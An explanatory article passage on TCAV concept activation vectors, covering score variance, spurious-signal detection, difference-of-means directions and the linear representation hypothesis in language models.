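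Wenkmann and Garreau call such inputs borderline points. They offer this explanation as an intuition, which they support with experiments but do not prove. In the statistical model of *α-TCAV*, the variance persists only if the true sensitivity is exactly zero. If the sensitivity is small but not zero, its sign becomes stable with enough random examples. Wenkmann and Garreau's main experiments used values of N from 10 to 300, at which a small sensitivity may be hard to tell from zero.

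*E-TCAV* attributes the variance to the choice of classifier instead, and reports much steadier scores when the CAV is computed as a difference of means. Wenkmann and Garreau also found that this method gave the most stable CAVs for a given computing time. But using a difference of means cannot remove borderline points, which exist for any CAV.

### Many runs or a smoother score

Wenkmann and Garreau advise dividing the available random examples among many runs and averaging the scores, much as Kim's group did in 2018. If the runs are independent, the variance of the average is inversely proportional to the number of runs. Their experiment with 2,000 random examples confirmed that more runs gave a steadier average. They recommend training one CAV on all the data only when the user needs the direction itself, for example to remove a bias from a network.

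Ekkehard Schnoor and his co-workers object in *α-TCAV* that splitting the data makes each CAV noisier, which pulls the average towards 0.5. For example, if a photograph's true sensitivity is positive and twice as large as the random error of a CAV made from all the data, that CAV gives the right sign 98% of the time. Splitting the data into 100 runs makes each CAV's error ten times larger, so each gives the right sign only 58% of the time. The average over the runs is then stable but close to 0.58, which makes the concept look nearly neutral.

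They propose making one CAV from all the data and replacing the count of positive signs with a smooth score:

smooth score = average of Φ(S(x) / τ(x)) over the class's inputs

Here τ(x) is the standard deviation of the sensitivity S(x) caused by the CAV's randomness. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns 0 into 0.5, 2 into 0.98 and −2 into 0.02. A clearly positive sensitivity still counts as almost 1, but one that could easily be noise counts as about a half. If the errors are normally distributed and the user has no prior expectation, each term is the probability that the true sensitivity is positive. In the zebra example, if the CAV's random error has a standard deviation of 0.1 in every direction, the 7-degree turn lowers the smooth score from 0.66 to 0.53, rather than from 0.8 to 0.4.

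A second version divides S(x)/τ(x) by √(s − 1) before applying Φ. Schnoor's group proved that, under the normal model, this version has the same expected value as the average of s runs and a variance no larger than that average's. They tested both versions on bird photographs, with ten attributes, ten classes and 250 repetitions per setting. The second version had the lowest variance, and the ordinary score from a single CAV had the highest. The ranking of the concepts hardly changed.

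The two recommendations conflict less than they seem to. Averaging many runs reduces the variance when one counts signs. The smooth score makes the split unnecessary, but the user has to estimate the CAV's covariance and rely on a normal approximation. The bird experiment measured accuracy only by agreement with a CAV made from a separate reference set, so it does not show that the smooth score is closer to what the network uses. When the researchers balanced that reference set across species, its results changed considerably. They note that smoothing cannot correct a CAV that captures something other than the intended concept.

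### Shortcuts that the user does not suspect

TCAV tests only the concepts that someone thinks of. This matters when a network has learned a spurious signal, a feature that predicts a class in the training data but has no real connection to that class. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, including Been Kim, studied this case in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022).

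The researchers used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. To create a shortcut, they added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a background blur to the training pictures of a single class. They then added the same signal to other pictures and measured how often the network switched to that class. They called a network spurious if this happened more than 85% of the time, and normal if it happened less than 10% of the time for every signal. This showed what each network relied on without using any explanation method.

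When given the signal itself as a concept, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur. It did not wrongly flag normal networks, whereas saliency maps often highlighted a signal that the network did not use. But when given only ordinary medical concepts, TCAV produced scores that did not differ significantly between normal networks and networks that relied on the signal. This doesn't prove that the scores were the same, but a user who tested only those concepts would have had no warning that a network relied on the signal.

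Adebayo and colleagues also gave explanations to 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. This filled a gap in the 2018 work, which had shown people only saliency maps. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for use. The researchers told some of them about possible spurious signals and left the others uninformed. The median ratings for TCAV and for a control group without explanations were:

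| Group | Normal network | Spurious network |
|---|---|---|
| TCAV, uninformed | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV, informed | 3 | 2 |
| No explanation, uninformed | 4 | 4 |
| No explanation, informed | 3 | 4 |

Informed users of TCAV were the only group to reject the spurious network. Informed users of a saliency method, or of a method that ranks training pictures by influence, gave it a 3. This is the best evidence that TCAV can help people find a fault. However, informed TCAV users also rated the normal network one point lower than uninformed TCAV users did, so both groups rated the two networks one point apart. The information may have made people more suspicious in general rather than better at telling the networks apart.

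Adebayo and colleagues advise users to identify the suspected signal in advance and test it against the class it might predict. When nobody suspects a particular signal, ICON, from Rane and colleagues, can help somewhat because it measures how much variation the listed concepts leave unexplained. In a network that estimated people's age from brain scans, they left about 22% of the variation in the final output unexplained. A large unexplained share can mean that a concept is missing from the list or that the network represents a listed concept nonlinearly, and ICON cannot yet distinguish between the two.

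## From concept vectors to the linear representation hypothesis

A user can end up with the wrong direction even with a relevant concept and clean examples. A linear classifier looks for the direction that best separates the concept examples from the random ones, but the concept may move the activations in a different direction. Researchers who study language models later met the same problem, because they too use directions both to read a concept and to change it.

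### The classifier's normal and the difference of means

Suppose that adding stripes to a picture raises the activation of the first neuron in the two-neuron layer by 1 and leaves the second unchanged. The concept's direction is then (1, 0). Other things in the pictures tend to raise or lower both activations together. Within each group of pictures, the two activations each have a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.8.

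A classifier can use the second neuron even though it carries no information about stripes by itself. When the second neuron is unusually high, the first is probably also high for reasons unrelated to stripes, so the classifier can subtract 0.8 times the second from the first. This lowers the standard deviation of the noise from 1 to 0.6, while the gap between the groups stays at 1. If the noise is normally distributed, accuracy rises from 69% to 80%. The best classifier's normal is therefore proportional to (1, −0.8), about 39 degrees away from the concept's direction.

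If the gradient of the zebra logit is (0.5, 1) for every zebra photograph, adding stripes raises the logit by 0.5. But the dot product of the gradient with the classifier's CAV, (1, −0.8), is 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, so the TCAV score is 0 instead of the 1 that the concept's own direction would give.

A difference of means avoids this error because noise that affects both groups equally averages out. Frederik Pahde and his colleagues recommend it for this reason in *Navigating Neural Space*. They took the argument from brain imaging, where a classifier's weights also mix the signal with unrelated activity.

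To test the idea, they measured the true direction of a concept. They added timestamps to photographs of skin, brightened X-rays of hands and changed the body parts of synthetic birds, then compared each picture's activation vectors with and without the concept. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, the difference of means was closer to the true direction than the classifier's normal was, although the normal was better at separating pictures with the concept from those without it.

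They also computed TCAV scores for the birds. Each of the ten classes had one defining body part and the other parts were random, so an accurate network had to use the defining part. They measured success by the score's distance from 0.5. The difference of means reached the maximum distance in all three networks, but the classifiers did not in two of them. However, this measure doesn't distinguish scores above 0.5 from scores below it. In the zebra example, the wrong score of 0 would be rated as highly as the correct score of 1.

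An experiment on removing shortcuts gives better evidence. Pahde's group retrained networks with a penalty on sensitivity along the timestamp's CAV, then used a separate method to estimate how much of each decision came from the timestamp's pixels. In VGG16, this share fell from 62% to 26% when the CAV was a difference of means, but only to 54% when it came from the best of four classifiers. The correction can also reduce accuracy on clean pictures, which fell from 84% to 76% in ResNet-18, while accuracy on pictures with the timestamp rose from 54% to 73%.

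### When a difference of means misleads

Averaging removes only the variation that both groups share. If the striped photographs contain more grass than the random ones, and the extra grass raises the second neuron's average activation by 0.6, the difference of means approaches (1, 0.6) as the user collects more pictures. Neither more such pictures nor a better formula can fix this entanglement of stripes with grass.

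The choice of contrast examples can also change the direction. In *Concept Activation Vectors*, Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) studied the worst case by manipulating a CAV to push the sensitivities of whole classes towards a sign chosen in advance. They also show that the two kinds of CAV lie on a continuous scale. As ridge regression, a linear method, penalises large weights more heavily, its normal approaches the difference of means.

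A concept may also lack a single direction. In *How are linear representations learned?*, Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) compute the difference of means between squares and circles twice, once among red shapes and once among blue ones. If the cosine similarity α between the two differences is 1, shape has the same direction in both colours. In a convolutional network trained on pictures of coloured objects, α rose and fell during training, then levelled off well below 1.

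This matters for a probe that someone trains on red shapes and applies to blue ones. Its error rate is approximately

error ≈ Φ(−α · d / 2σ)

Here d is the distance between the means of the blue squares and the blue circles, σ is the standard deviation of the blue shapes' scores, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are four standard deviations apart, the error is 2% when α is 1 and 16% when α is 0.5. The probe still works fairly well in the second case, although the shape directions for red and blue are 60 degrees apart. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) makes the same point about image models, where a classifier may separate the values of a concept even if no consistent direction leads from one value to another.

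### The hypothesis

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, popularised the linear representation hypothesis. They proposed that activation vectors break down into features that one can understand separately, and that each feature has a direction. An activation vector is then a weighted sum:

**a** = x₁**W**₁ + x₂**W**₂ + x₃**W**₃ + …

Each **W** is the direction of one feature, and each x is the strength of that feature in the input. The features can be complicated functions of the input, and only the step from features to activations is linear.

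One theoretical argument for the linear representation hypothesis is that most of a network's computation consists of multiplying activations by weights and adding the results. If a layer stores a feature as a direction, a neuron in the next layer can pick it out in a single step. The network would need more layers to do this if the feature were stored in a nonlinear format.

A layer can represent more features than it has neurons, which Elhage and colleagues call superposition. This is possible if most features are absent from any one input, because their directions then need only be roughly perpendicular. In one small network, they found five features stored in two dimensions, with their directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring unit vectors in this arrangement have a dot product of 0.31, so a probe along one feature's direction also picks up 31% of the neighbouring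 feature's strength.

Superposition would affect TCAV even if the CAV matched the concept's direction exactly. A step in the direction of stripes would also move the activations slightly along the directions of other features that may influence the logit. Since the TCAV score depends only on the sign of each change in the logit, these small effects could determine the score for a concept that has no effect of its own.

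Lee and colleagues counted two new papers that used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2022 and 447 in 2025. They adopt Lewis Smith's 2024 distinction between a strong and a weak form of the hypothesis. The strong form is that networks represent all their features as directions, so one counterexample refutes it. The weak form covers only some features and is nearly impossible to refute, because its defenders can always reply that a counterexample was not one of those features.

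Lee and colleagues therefore want researchers to state the claim for one particular model, layer, feature and set of inputs, all of which a TCAV user already has to specify.

### Reading a concept and changing it

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) separates three meanings of "linear". In the subspace sense, a concept such as gender is a vector difference shared by many pairs of words, as in older work on word vectors. In the measurement sense, a linear probe can detect the concept. In the intervention sense, adding a vector to the activations changes the concept in the model's output.

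TCAV finds a direction for measuring a concept, then uses the same direction for an intervention, the very small change described by a derivative. This is risky because the best directions for measuring and intervening can differ. In the zebra example, the best direction for measuring stripes was (1, −0.8), but the best direction for adding them was (1, 0).

Park and colleagues proved that the three senses can be unified in the last layer of a language model. There, the model scores each possible next word by taking the dot product of a vector for the text so far and a vector for the word. The log-odds of "queen" against "king" are therefore the dot product of the text vector and the difference between the two word vectors. This makes the difference a probe for gender, but adding it to the text vector might change other things too, such as the language.

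They solve this with the causal inner product, a different way of measuring angles in which concepts that can vary independently, such as gender and language, are perpendicular. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as a change of coordinates that multiplies the word vectors by a matrix A and the text vectors by the inverse transpose of A, which leaves the model's predictions unchanged. In the new coordinates, the same direction can be used to read a concept and to change it.

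The proof covers only the last layer, because it relies on the formula that turns this layer into word probabilities. Most experiments find that probes and interventions work best in the middle layers, and Lee and colleagues list the reason for this as an open problem. The perpendicular directions are also weaker evidence than they seem. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and Nandi (2024) argue that they would appear almost everywhere, since even random vectors are nearly perpendicular in a space with many dimensions.

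The original theory also applied only to concepts with a natural opposite. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) extended it to concepts without one, such as "animal". This extension is closer to TCAV, which usually compares a concept with random pictures.

### Probes and displacements

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, give each feature a representation vector, which the feature adds to the activations, and a probe vector, which is used to read the feature from them. A good probe vector must be nearly perpendicular to the representation vectors of all other features, so it can point in a different direction from its own feature's representation vector. In the zebra example, the noise lies mostly along (1, 1), and the classifier's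 normal is 84 degrees from that line.

They also show that a network can store features linearly without making them readable by linear probes. Suppose a layer stores m features, of which at most k are active at once. The number of neurons needed grows roughly as k log(m/k) if any method of reading the features is allowed, but roughly as k² log m if only linear probes are. With linear probes, ten times as many active features would then require about a hundred times as many neurons, rather than about ten times as many.

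Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that a probe and a displacement (a step in activation space) are different kinds of mathematical object, even though a computer stores both as lists of numbers. The two behave differently when the units of the activations change. In many networks, such a change can leave every output the same, because one can halve a neuron's activation and double its outgoing weights.

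Doing this to the first neuron in the zebra example has the following effect:

| | Original units | First neuron halved |
|---|---|---|
| Step that adds stripes | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0) |
| Gradient of the zebra logit | (0.5, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Best classifier's normal | (1, −0.8) | (2, −0.8) |
| Gradient · step | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gradient · normal | −0.3 | 1.2 |

The network makes the same predictions as before, and adding stripes still raises the logit by 0.5. But the sensitivity along the classifier's normal has changed sign, so the TCAV score changes from 0 to 1. With a difference of means, the sign stays the same in any units. This is a stronger argument for the difference of means than the bird experiments, because it does not depend on a particular dataset.

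Yao and colleagues conclude that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of claims, and that evidence for one does not necessarily support another. Lee and colleagues likewise distinguish forming a representation from using it, since a concept can be decoded from a network that does not use it. TCAV addresses both, but its test of use is weak because it only checks whether one logit would rise. Lee and colleagues require the intervention to change behaviour as a real change in the feature would.

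### TCAV's place in the history

TCAV looks like an early version of this research programme, and some of the same people worked on both. Martin Wattenberg co-wrote the 2018 TCAV paper and later *Toy Models of Superposition* and a 2023 study of a network that plays the board game Othello. He and Been Kim also co-wrote *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), led by Thomas McGrath. That paper used linear probes to trace when human chess concepts became readable in AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Schnoor and colleagues count it as a successful application of CAVs, so the influence of the 2018 work is clear in this case.

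There is less evidence linking TCAV to the hypothesis itself. Elhage and colleagues list word vectors first among the findings that motivated them, followed by directions in image generators and interpretable neurons. They do not cite TCAV in their 57 references. Garg and colleagues trace the idea from word vectors through Alain and Bengio's probes to the steering of language models. The survey by Lee and colleagues does not cite TCAV either, but this is weaker evidence because they deliberately focused on work that uses the hypothesis's name.

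Word vectors and linear probes came before both projects and are enough to explain the resemblance, though a shared author could have carried ideas from one to the other without a citation. Influence the other way is better documented, since *Navigating Neural Space* cites *Toy Models of Superposition* to support treating concepts as directions.

### Evidence for and against linearity

In one of the best tests of the hypothesis, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg examined a language model trained only on lists of Othello moves. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were only 62–75% accurate, but probes for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99% in the fourth of seven layers.

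Labelling pieces "black" or "white" gives the same information as labelling them "mine" or "yours" if one knows whose turn it is. But suppose the network stores "mine" as +1 and "yours" as −1. Black pieces are then at +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is to move, so a boundary that classifies the colours correctly on one turn reverses them on the next.

If researchers could redefine a feature whenever a probe failed, almost no result would count against the hypothesis. But Chris Olah, a co-author of *Toy Models of Superposition*, had already predicted that this model might use a different set of linear features. Nanda also used the probes' directions to edit the board stored in the activations, and the model then made moves that were legal on the edited board. This is evidence that the model used these directions.

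Other results contradict the strong form. Joshua Engels and colleagues found that the language models GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week as points on a circle. If the days are evenly spaced, the step from Thursday to Friday points 154 degrees away from the step from Monday to Tuesday, so no single direction means "one day later". A CAV for "Monday" could still be accurate, because a straight line can separate one point on the circle from the other six, so high accuracy would not reveal the circle to a TCAV user. Yao and colleagues note that the circle is compatible with a broader version of the hypothesis, in which a feature may occupy a flat plane rather than a line.

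Jonathan Crabbé and Mihaela van der Schaar departed further from TCAV in 2022 by representing a concept as a region of activation space, which can have a curved boundary, rather than a direction. This suits a concept whose examples form several separate clusters. But a more flexible boundary is harder to interpret, since a powerful probe may learn the concept from the labelled examples instead of revealing how the network represents it.

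In language models, directions made from labelled examples often work well. In 2025 Isha Agarwal, Saharsha Navani and Fazl Barez tested probes and steering for six traits, including truthfulness, sycophancy and refusal. Steering adds a vector to the activations while the model generates text. Lee and colleagues reported that both methods worked best at the fifteenth layer of a 28-layer model.

Success also depends on the feature. Jack Merullo and colleagues found linear relations between words that often occur together in the training text, such as countries and their capitals, but not between rarer pairs, such as companies and their chief executives. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026) calls the hypothesis "largely confirmed" in language models. That is fair if it means many features have useful directions, but a user still has to check each new concept.

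### Concepts without a human name

In 2025 Been Kim, John Hewitt and Robert Geirhos argued in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that human words may not fit the concepts that models form, and proposed coining new words for those concepts. Elhage and colleagues also allow for features that people do not yet understand, such as a chemical structure that AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, might have discovered.

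Othello is a mild example, since "mine" and "yours" are ordinary words. A user who tried only "black" and "white" would have gotten inaccurate classifiers and might have concluded that the network did not represent the board.
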